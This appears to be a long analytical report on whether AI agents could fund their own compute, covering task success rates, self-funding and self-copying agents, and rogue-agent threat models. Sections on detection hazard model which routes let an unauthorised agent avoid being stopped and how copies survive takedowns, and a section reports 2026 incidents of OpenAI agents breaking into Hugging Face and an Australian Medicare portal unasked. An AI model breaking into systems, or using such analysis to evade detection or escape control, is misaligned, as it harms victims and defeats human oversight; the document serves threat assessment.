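A low ratio means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the agent fails at a fair number of short tasks but completes a fair number of long ones. Differences between tasks can produce this pattern even if every task follows the half-life model. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours for the agent, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's 50% horizon over all tasks is then about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Almost all of its failures at short lengths are on hard tasks, and almost all of its successes at long lengths are on easy ones.

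METR's own runs show such differences. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that longer tasks are fairly steadily harder for AI models, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. A single curve fitted across that range would tend to be too shallow, which lowers the ratio.

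In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton proposes an alternative to the half-life model that does not divide tasks into subtasks. He treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent of strength h completes a task of difficulty t with probability h ÷ (h + t). The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under this model, a four-hour task is a single, more difficult task, so we could not calculate the chance of completing it by multiplying the chances for four one-hour tasks.

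Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis that used the more flexible Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k). This is the half-life model when k = 1, and a value below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. A k of 0.6 implies that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is 0.15 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Ord concluded that an agent that gets through the start of a task is less likely to fail later.

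Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. If success follows the type of curve that METR fits and the ratio is below a quarter, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising, because differences between tasks can hide any of these trends. The three newest models in the table all have ratios below a quarter.

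Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing one two-hour task of the same kind, but if it rises, the two short successes are more likely. For each of the five strongest models on METR's original suite, two successes at a given length were more likely than one success at double the length, so the failure rate seems to rise. There was no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in either version of the suite.

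The result is fragile, however. On METR's newer suite, it held for three of the five models for which Zhao could compare runs from different batches. It held for none of ten models when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. It also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the result is right, the cause could be mistakes piling up during the task, or difficulty growing faster than the time a person needs.

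For an actor choosing a route, the differences between tasks matter more than the exact shape of the curve. Suppose an agent always succeeds at a third of its tasks, never succeeds at another third, and succeeds half the time at the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, but its chance of completing a randomly chosen task twice in a row is 42%, rather than the 25% it would be if every task had a 50% success rate. A loop repeats the same conversions, so an agent that has completed it once has good reason to expect to complete it again. An agent starting a new chain has no such assurance, because any step could be one at which it always fails.

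Zhao cites two findings consistent with this account. Nguyen and Fithian observed that repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Merlet Echavarría estimated that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its 50% horizon for a single attempt. Under the half-life model, it would be four times shorter.

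### Success rates on real work

The success rates of OpenAI's agents on research tasks inside the company also fall more slowly than the half-life model implies. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates the October rate at 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so under the half-life model their success rate would be 0.46², or 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, while the model would give 5% for the longer tasks.

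Success rates also vary widely with the type of work, and task length alone would not predict most of this variation. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

The success rate is far lower than one might expect from METR's figures for the newest models. A rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's suite. The comparison is rough because the models are different and come from different companies. But Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from the same kind of company data that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that the gap is growing. METR gives several reasons to expect a gap, including that all its tasks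 can be scored automatically and that very few of them are "punishing" (quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*). In a chain that spends real money, a single mistake can be expensive.

### A simulated exercise with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models on a 32-step exercise in a simulated company network. In April 2026 a model completed the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a later checkpoint, a version saved further into training, completed it in 6 of 10.

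If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate for the whole chain would imply 96% per step (0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963), and a 60% rate would imply 98% (0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984). Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the number of complete runs. This is the main reason to expect sudden improvements on long chains, because an agent that gets slightly better at each step can go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

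The 96% figure assumes that the steps are equally difficult and independent, which is doubtful. Steps in a realistic exercise differ in difficulty, and one hard step could account for all the failures. An agent that passes 31 steps every time and the remaining one 30% of the time also completes 3 runs in 10, and only improvement on that one step would raise its completion rate. The steps also affect each other, because something an agent learns early can help with several later steps, and an early false assumption can make them fail. An agent may also be able to retry a failed step, in which case 96% is its success rate per step after several attempts.

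Ten runs is also a small sample. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, or between 92% and 99% per step. The difference between April and May could even be due to chance.

### Experiments that change only the length

METR's long and short tasks are different tasks, so difficulty changes along with length. Some researchers have instead given models the same kind of task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 such runs. Except where the task was trivial for the AI being tested, success fell geometrically with length, as in the half-life model.

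The rate of decline depended on the structure of the task almost as much as on the model. Every model's success rate fell fastest on Cipher, a task in which the model applies a sequence of edits and one wrong edit makes all later steps wrong, however well the model reasons afterwards. Success rates fell more slowly on other tasks, which required the model to keep a ledger or follow a chain of references. Many conversions resemble Cipher because good work at later steps, such as setting up a data centre, can't repair an earlier mistake, such as ordering the wrong type of chip.

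An agent's mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Qu and colleagues point out that agents often build on their earlier outputs, so a small inaccuracy can spread to later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts for a long task, so that only the execution could go wrong. Models made more errors when the record of their previous steps already contained errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided it. When errors make later errors more likely, the success rate falls faster than the half-life model implies, and starting over can help more than making another correction.

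### Checking and retrying

Multiplying success rates assumes that each step gets only one attempt. An agent that can detect a failed step and repeat it is much more likely to complete the chain. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time have a 35% chance of all succeeding. If the agent can retry each step once and the attempts are independent, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 90% of the time.

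The extra work a failure causes depends on how soon the agent notices and how much it has to redo. The table gives the average number of step attempts needed to complete a chain when each attempt succeeds 90% of the time.

| When the agent notices a failure, and what it repeats | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At once; repeats only the failed step | 11 | 56 |
| At once; starts again from the beginning | 19 | 1,930 |
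| At the end; starts again from the beginning | 29 | 9,700 |

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, an agent that checks its work after every step needs 1/0.9 attempts per step on average, so its cost rises in proportion to the length of the chain. An agent that checks only at the end has to redo the whole chain after any failure, so a chain of n steps takes n/0.9ⁿ step attempts on average, which grows exponentially. A careful person is paid roughly in proportion to the hours worked, so as chains get longer, an agent that can't check its work along the way will eventually cost more than a person, even if each attempt is very cheap.

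These figures assume that the checks are perfect and use no resources. If a check catches only 80% of failed steps, and the agent repeats a step until it passes, about 2% of the steps that pass are still wrong. The ten-step chain then succeeds 80% of the time, no matter how many retries the agent is allowed. Checks that reject good work waste further resources.

Software is unusually easy to check, because an agent can run the code and see whether it works. Judgement is much harder to check, and an agent that can't tell good plans from bad ones gains little from producing many of them. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November results, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

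Retries also help much less when there are some tasks the agent can't do at all. If an agent always succeeds at a third of its tasks, never at another third and half the time at the rest, a second attempt raises its average success rate from 50% to only 58%. If the attempts were independent, the rate would rise to 75%. No number of attempts can raise it above 67%. When an agent always fails at a step, it has to find another way to do it, hire somebody, or take a route that avoids it.

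Agents have become better at changing their approach after a failure. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the same unsuccessful action. Agents still struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback.

Each retry adds to a loop's costs. In the chip-renting loop with a gain of 1.2, the agent breaks even only if at least five in six of its attempts succeed. Failures again slow loops with thin margins the most. If one in ten attempts at the paid work fails, monthly growth falls from 6.6% to 1.3% in the renting loop from the previous section, but only from 7.8% to 7.1% in the loop that buys chips.

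Retries take time as well as compute, and comparing time can give the opposite result. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so repeating digital work may add only hours to a loop that lasts for months. An agent can also run several attempts at once, which uses more compute but hardly any more time, if it can recognise the one that worked. Duplicating a physical delivery is more expensive. If the wrong chips arrive after 12 months and the supplier takes another 12 to replace them free of charge, that pass through the loop takes 26 months instead of 14. Its growth rate falls from 7.8% to 4.2% a month, well below what the actor could have earned by renting without mistakes.

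## Agents that must pay for their own compute

The chip-renting loop, from compute to labour to money and back to compute, is the shortest complete loop available to an AI agent. Qu and colleagues ask what it would take for an agent to run such a loop without a sponsor. They call such an agent "self-sovereign" and describe four levels of independence.

At level 1, a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, compute and means of payment, and can switch it off. At level 2, the agent controls its own funds and its expected revenue covers its costs. It still runs on one particular host, so shutting down that host stops the agent, however much money it holds. At level 3, the agent can start new copies of itself, and at level 4 it can also revise its own strategies and code when markets or platform rules change. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw little evidence that agents could support themselves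 for long under realistic conditions. They add that one profitable kind of work could be enough to support an agent.

### Where each cost enters

The five costs in the break-even condition affect the loop at different points. The price of running the model determines how much work the agent can do per dollar. Outside tools add a cost to each job. Cloud servers cost the same each day whether or not the agent finds work. Transaction fees take a share of each payment, and failed attempts use up compute without earning anything.

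In the chip-renting loop, the agent paid only for chip time. In this example, it also pays 10 cents per job for tools, $1 a day for a server and 2% of its revenue in fees. The table shows one 15-day pass at a smaller scale, at a larger scale, and at the larger scale with one job in ten failing.

| | $100 of chip time | $1,000 of chip time | $1,000, one job in ten fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $120 | $1,200 | $1,080 |
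| Chip time | $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Tools | $4 | $40 | $40 |
| Server | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Fees | $2.40 | $24 | $21.60 |
| Loop gain | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.003 |
| Doubling time | never | 98 days | 9 years |

The smaller agent slowly loses money because its $15 server bill is an eighth of its revenue. The larger agent pays the same $15 and grows, so an agent can be too small to support itself even when each job is profitable.

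The agent in the last column meets the break-even condition and could keep running, but it would need nine years to double its money. An agent that exactly broke even could also keep running, but its resources would not grow.

An agent can run out of money even if its expected revenue covers its compute costs, so it needs both a surplus and a reserve. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes a test world in which agents pay for every call to a model and every day they take part, earn credit by completing tasks, and drop out when their balance reaches zero. An agent that ended each day either $1 up or $1 down, with equal chances, would break even on average but would be certain to run out of money eventually. If it ended 55% of days up and started with $10, it would have a 13% chance of ever running out. Starting with $20 would reduce that to about 2%.

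Agents in this test world can also transfer credit to each other. Transfers don't change the population's total credit, so agents that trade only among themselves will use up their compute unless someone outside the group pays for some of their work.

### The cost of copies

Qu and colleagues give a separate condition for level 3, which is that a line of copies persists if new instances start faster than others take them down. How fast new instances start depends on money as well as technical ability.

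Suppose each instance has a surplus of $2 a day and setting up another costs $100. Each can then pay for one copy every 50 days, so the number of instances grows only if they run for more than 50 days on average before somebody stops them. An agent that exactly breaks even meets the condition for level 2, but it has no surplus to spend on copies, so it would fail the condition for level 3 as soon as its savings ran out. Even when the level 3 condition holds, a small group of copies can die out by chance, which a later section examines.

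Qu and colleagues expect early versions of these agents to pay part of their income to their developers, who would otherwise have less reason to build them. If the developer takes half the surplus in the example, each instance needs 100 days to fund a copy.

### A shop with real customers

Some agents have earned real money, though reports often give only the revenue. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. They also mention a model that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent using that model around the clock would spend about $168 a week, so the same revenue would give it a loop gain of about 1.2 before any other costs. One week of revenue is also little evidence that readers and advertisers would want another 2,000 posts.

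Project Vend lasted longer, and its report covered profits. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

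Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and check suppliers' prices in a web browser. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waiting times. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

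Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive. In one message, it praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and reported a total of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour Cash's management.

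People did much of the work, including delivering goods, stocking the shelves and checking every purchase. They also stopped the agents from signing a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law has banned since 1958, and from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines run by agents at various companies, where Andon Labs could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. Charging for this help represents the loop more accurately, because an agent without it would have to hire somebody.

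Anthropic does not compare the shop's profits with the cost of running the models. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", and an agent that paid for its own compute would have had to pay for those messages too. The customers were also unusual. Many tried to trick the agents, which made trading harder, but an office full of AI researchers is more likely than most to buy from an AI shopkeeper.

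### A simulated year

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine without human help. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the current version lasts a simulated year and scores each model by its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

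*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test in which agents start with $500 and pay $2 a day. Their instructions also set a price of $100 per million output tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. A run takes 60 to 100 million of these, so paying for all of them would cost $6,000 to $10,000. A business that made $63,000 could afford this, but current models earn far less. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version with competing machines.

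Real prices are lower. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. At those prices, the same output would cost $2,400 to $4,000. Input tokens would add to that cost, because an agent rereads part of its records at every step.

Customers can also pay double for a version of Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times as fast. This would be a bad deal for an agent in the chip-renting loop. The agent spends most of its time waiting for payment, so the extra speed would help little, and doubling the price of compute would cut its loop gain from 1.2 to 0.6.

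Turning $500 into $63,000 on Vending-Bench multiplies the money by 126, but an agent couldn't keep growing its money at that rate with one machine. The machine has only so much space and so many customers, so once it is well stocked, having more money in the bank doesn't increase sales. A successful machine provides a steady income, and its owner would have to find more locations or another business to keep growing.

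### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do work that clients have paid for. Its 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Experts compare each result with the freelancer's own work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60, though half cost $200 or less.

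At the launch in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard. The record reached 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% by 10 November, when Fable 5.2 led the ranking in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each completed about 21%.

These rates are more informative alongside the cost of each attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives spending limits of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. At launch, the limit was $30. The results below assume that an agent earns the average price for each project it completes and nothing for the others.

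| Agent | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending limit | Loop gain at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | $16 | $30 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 | 0.79 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 | 1.05 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | 0.67 |

Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 but had three times the budget, so the weaker model could have been the better investment. The agents often spent less than the limit, which would raise all the gains in the last column. Fable 5 would break even at an average of $100 per attempt, and Fable 5.2, with a success rate of 41.3%, at $261.

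The estimate assumes that agents succeed equally often at cheap and expensive projects. At launch, they succeeded mostly at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval, some of which are probably small jobs. If every completed project had paid only $200, Fable 5 would have had to spend less than $32 per attempt to break even, and Fable 5.2 less than $83.

An agent could earn much more if it knew in advance which projects it would complete. If it attempted only those projects, its loop gain at the average price would be above 4 even at a cost of $150. But project length would not help it much in choosing, because success rates on the index did not fall as human working time rose, as they did on METR's software tasks.

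Agents also struggle to recognise bad work after finishing it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that inspected each result as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts accepted 6.25%. If an agent had used this judge to decide what to send, clients would have rejected at least 65% of what they received. In an earlier analysis by Scale Labs, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, while 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. Faulty files are easy to detect, but an agent that can't recognise poor design will keep submitting it.

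No client paid the agents for these projects, and the index leaves out most of the work of running a business. The agents receive a finished brief and all the necessary files, and don't have to find the client or discuss changes. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that because the tasks are so self-contained, even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

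Fable 5.2 can at least prepare a business. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, describes asking the model to launch one that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the user's time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments, produced the first issues, and proposed prices and a marketing plan. This labour starts to be converted into money only when somebody subscribes.

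### What happens when many agents sell the same work

The calculations for freelance projects use the prices clients paid human freelancers. An agent could charge those prices only while clients had no cheaper option. If Fable 5.2 can complete a $632 project for $150, a client who knows how to use the model can do the same. The agent can then charge only for the trouble it saves the client, such as writing instructions and checking the result.

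Clients have already begun to do small jobs themselves. According to Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), Upwork told investors that AI was hurting client activity on contracts of $500 or less. The typical project on the Remote Labor Index falls in that range. In 2025, Upwork postings fell by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Some of the work that agents do best is therefore disappearing from the market.

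Price also matters more to the clients who still hire. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Demand for the types of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who would win a contract, while the hourly rate became a better one. A new agent with no ratings can therefore find work more easily, but it will have to compete on price.

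The number of Upwork contracts in generative AI and creative work grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average revenue per contract fell by 13%. Total revenue from these contracts therefore rose by about 65%. Some of the fall per contract may reflect smaller jobs rather than lower prices. If prices in the chip-renting loop fell by 13%, its gain would drop from 1.2 to 1.04, and the agent would need eight months to double its money instead of two. If prices fell by 17%, the agent's money would stop growing.

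Cheaper compute could make up for lower prices, but competing agents can buy it too. As long as the work remains profitable, more agents have a reason to enter the market, and prices will tend to fall towards the cost of compute. In theory, sellers could prevent this by agreeing on prices, but when the models in the Vending-Bench competition discussed prices by e-mail, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

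Demand for other kinds of work may grow. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe this finding, but it fits Huxiu's report that freelance services in which people work with AI grew by 72%. However, clients asked for expert experience in nearly half of the AI-related IT projects, so much of this growth may be unavailable to an agent working alone.

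The size of the market is another limit. The research firm Vollna counted about 2.2 million Upwork postings in 2025. If every posting led to a contract at the average price in the Remote Labor Index, the work would be worth $1.4 billion a year. An agent that started with $100 and doubled its money every 57 days would need all of this work after about three years. A thousand copies that each started with $100 would need it after about 17 months, and would compete with each other for jobs well before then.

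## How the risk of detection changes the best route

An actor working without permission can lose its resources if someone discovers and stops it. The chance of this is its *detection hazard*, which we can measure per month or per conversion. If an agent runs on a server whose owner occasionally checks the logs, its risk depends mainly on how long it stays there, whereas if a bank examines each of its payments, the number of payments matters most. These two kinds of risk affect short and long loops very differently.

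### Risk per month and risk per conversion

The renting loop from the earlier example grows at 6.6% a month and the buying loop at 7.8%. If the actor loses everything when discovered, and the hazard (the rate of discovery) is 3% a month, the chance of still operating after t months is e^(−0.03t). The growth rate of the average outcome therefore falls by 3 percentage points, to 3.6% for renting and 4.8% for buying. Because a monthly hazard lowers every loop's growth rate by the same amount, it can make a loop not worth running but can't change which loop grows fastest.

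If the risk is instead 5% per conversion, the actor gets through a pass undetected 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.857), since both loops have three conversions. The average loop gain therefore falls to 86% of its former value. For renting it drops from 1.14 to 0.98, and the average stock shrinks by about 1% a month. For buying it drops from 3 to 2.57, and the average stock still grows by 6.7% a month. Renting is affected much more because it involves 18 conversions a year, while buying involves fewer than three. Renting stops growing on average when the risk per conversion reaches 4.3%, and buying when it reaches 31%.

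This kind of risk can change which loop is best. If the actor collects 90% of the list price for its work, renting gives growth of 12.4% a month and buying gives 8.7%. Buying becomes the better choice once the risk per conversion exceeds 2.9%. An unauthorised actor may therefore prefer a slower route than a company with the same opportunities would choose.

For a one-off target, the actor cares about the chance of reaching it before anyone notices. The table compares three ways to multiply money by at least ten, again assuming that the actor collects 80% of the list price.

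| Plan | Months | Conversions | Chance of success at 3% a month | Chance of success at 5% per conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent 18 times | 36 | 54 | 34% | 6% |
| Buy three times | 42 | 9 | 28% | 63% |
| Buy twice, then rent once | 30 | 9 | 41% | 63% |

When the actor risks detection every month, buying alone is the worst plan, even though it has the higher growth rate. Two passes yield only nine times the money and a third takes another 14 months, whereas renting once at the end makes up the shortfall in two months.

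### Losing a share or losing everything

A hazard of 3% a month could also mean that the actor loses 3% of what it has each month, for example because payment services keep closing a few of its many accounts. The average outcome is the same as with a 3% monthly chance of losing everything, but the range of outcomes differs. An actor that starts the renting loop with $100 and loses 3% a month has about $235 after two years. If it instead faces a 3% risk of losing everything each month, it has a 49% chance of ending up with about $480 and a 51% chance of ending up with nothing.

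| Time in the renting loop | Chance of still operating | Money if still operating | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 49% | $480 | $235 |
| 5 years | 17% | $5,100 | $840 |
| 10 years | 3% | $260,000 | $7,100 |

Average holdings keep growing while survival becomes unlikely, because a few very large successes make up for many failures. After 23 months, the actor is more likely than not to have lost everything. The average is necessary for forecasting how much illicit actors will hold in total, but the chance of survival is more informative for predicting what will happen to one particular actor.

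Dividing the money among separate operations brings the total result closer to the average. If ten operations start with $10 each and each independently faces a 3% monthly hazard, the chance that at least one survives for two years is 99.9%. But small operations can be unprofitable. With the daily server bill from the earlier example, ten agents that each spent $100 on chip time per pass would all lose money, even if nobody found them.

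### Copies that somebody can find

Qu and colleagues' condition for a line of copies to persist is that new copies start faster than existing ones are taken down. This condition compares average rates, so a line that meets it can still die out by chance. The line can be modeled as a birth–death process, which biologists use for small populations.

Let b be the rate at which each copy starts new ones, d the rate at which somebody finds and stops each copy, and q the chance that a single copy and all its descendants are eventually gone. The next thing to happen to the first copy is either a takedown, with probability d/(b + d), or the start of a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). In the latter case there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

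q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q².

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. If takedowns are at least as fast as new starts, extinction is certain. Otherwise, the probability of extinction is d/b starting from one copy and (d/b)ⁿ starting from n copies, because all n lines have to fail.

In the earlier example, each copy could pay for a new one every 50 days. If copies run for an average of 100 days before somebody stops them, d/b is 0.5. A single copy's line then has a 50% chance of dying out, and if there are ten copies, the chance that all their lines die out is 0.1%. If copies run for an average of 60 days, d/b is 0.83, and these chances rise to 83% and 16%.

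These figures assume that a copy is as likely to start another on its first day as on its fiftieth. If a copy has to save for 50 days first, it may be stopped before it has enough, and the money is lost. With this risk included, a line started by one copy dies out 65% of the time when copies last 100 days on average, and always dies out when they last 60. Copies have to last more than 72 days on average, rather than 50, for the line to have any chance of lasting.

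A more serious problem is that the formula multiplies the chances of separate lines, which is correct only if people find the copies independently. Copies of one model share the same weights and usually the same software, and may depend on the same cloud company or payment service. Having many copies protects only against discoveries that affect one copy at a time. If there is a one-in-five chance that a single discovery exposes all of them, the chance of extinction is at least 20%, whether there are ten copies or ten thousand. If a shared weakness adds a hazard of 3% a month to the whole group, the group has at most a 49% chance of lasting two years and is certain to disappear eventually.

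### Two break-ins in 2026

OpenAI agents broke into outside systems twice in the summer of 2026. Both times they were looking for answers to tasks the company had set them, and nobody had told them to break in. The dates give some idea of how long such break-ins take to discover.

The larger incident affected Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a cybersecurity test obtained working credentials for Hugging Face accounts on 10 July and had extensive access to the platform's servers by 12 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July an internal security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs, and on 20 July the company connected them to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that Hugging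 Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI asked it to.

The other break-in was at a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from e-mails and text messages released in parliament. An agent researching medical spending got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, and on 10 September it wrote to a mailbox for public reports of security problems. Staff at the responsible agency read the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

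| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | 10 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds the activity | 19 July (day 9) | by 12 August (day 54) |
| Affected organisation knows | by 16 July (day 6) | 11 September (day 84) |
| Response | OpenAI starts stopping runs on 19 July (day 9) | agency confirms the weakness on 15 September (day 88) |

The Australian government's own systems never detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation would examine why. By the time anyone knew, there was probably nothing left to stop, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept access. The agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare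 web portal*. Late discovery doesn't stop a one-off chain that has already reached its target, but discovery on day 88 could still end a loop, because a loop has to keep running.

A sighting counts towards the detection hazard only if it leads to effective action, because otherwise the actor is free to continue. If people notice an agent in 10% of months but act effectively on only three in ten sightings, the hazard is 3% a month. For example, in late May a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system by 8 July, the tests resumed, and agents regained internet access the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning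 signs that the company missed or did not act on.

OpenAI began a retrospective review of billions of agent runs after the July attack on Hugging Face. During that review, it found the Medicare incident, a less conspicuous intrusion that different agents had carried out three weeks before the attack. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare incident might have remained unknown.

That also makes the delays in the table a poor guide to the usual time before discovery. The table can't include undiscovered incidents, so the typical delay may be longer. These agents also ran on their developer's own machines, where the company kept records it could search later. An agent running elsewhere might leave no such records, or its host might watch customers more closely.

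Even so, we can compare the delays with the time a loop would need to grow. With a constant hazard, the average stock grows only if the average time before the actor is stopped exceeds 1 divided by the growth rate. That threshold is about 13 months for the buying loop and 15 months for the renting loop. For the much faster chip-renting loop, which began with $100, it is 82 days with slow-paying clients and 13 days with prompt ones. If somebody usually stopped an unauthorised actor within nine days, as OpenAI did in July, none of these loops would grow on average. An average of 88 days would be long enough for both versions of the chip-renting loop to grow, though only just for the slow one.

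The agents didn't complete a loop in either incident. They gained files, credentials and access to servers, but did not turn these into money or more compute of their own. They came closest when agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages and pooling their computing power, but OpenAI was already supplying all of that power. The Hugging Face attack also did nothing for the scores of most agents involved, who already had the correct answer and continued because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. Afterwards OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. As with the six cents of compute in *RSIGym*, the consequences of discovery far outweighed the tiny gain from the conversion.

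Reporting rules would shorten only part of the delay. Of the 88 days between the Medicare break-in and the agency's confirmation, at least 29 passed between OpenAI recording the incident and writing to the agency. A legal deadline could remove most of those days, but not the weeks before OpenAI knew. On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks, including one to consider time limits for reporting such incidents. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), this does not yet oblige anyone to report.

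### Is buying compute the easiest link to break?

A rogue agent, one that nobody controls any longer, needs compute to keep running. People who study this threat disagree about whether governments could stop such agents when they buy or rent compute.

The argument in favour is that earning money illegally is hard to prevent, because there are many potential victims online, but spending it on compute is easier to control, because chips are physical objects and their sellers can check who is buying. An agent also becomes more conspicuous as it grows. If a model needs 128 chips to run, renting them costs about $16,700 a day at $5.45 an hour each, the median for the newest generation in Sarı's index. A customer that large is much easier to notice than one who rents a single chip.

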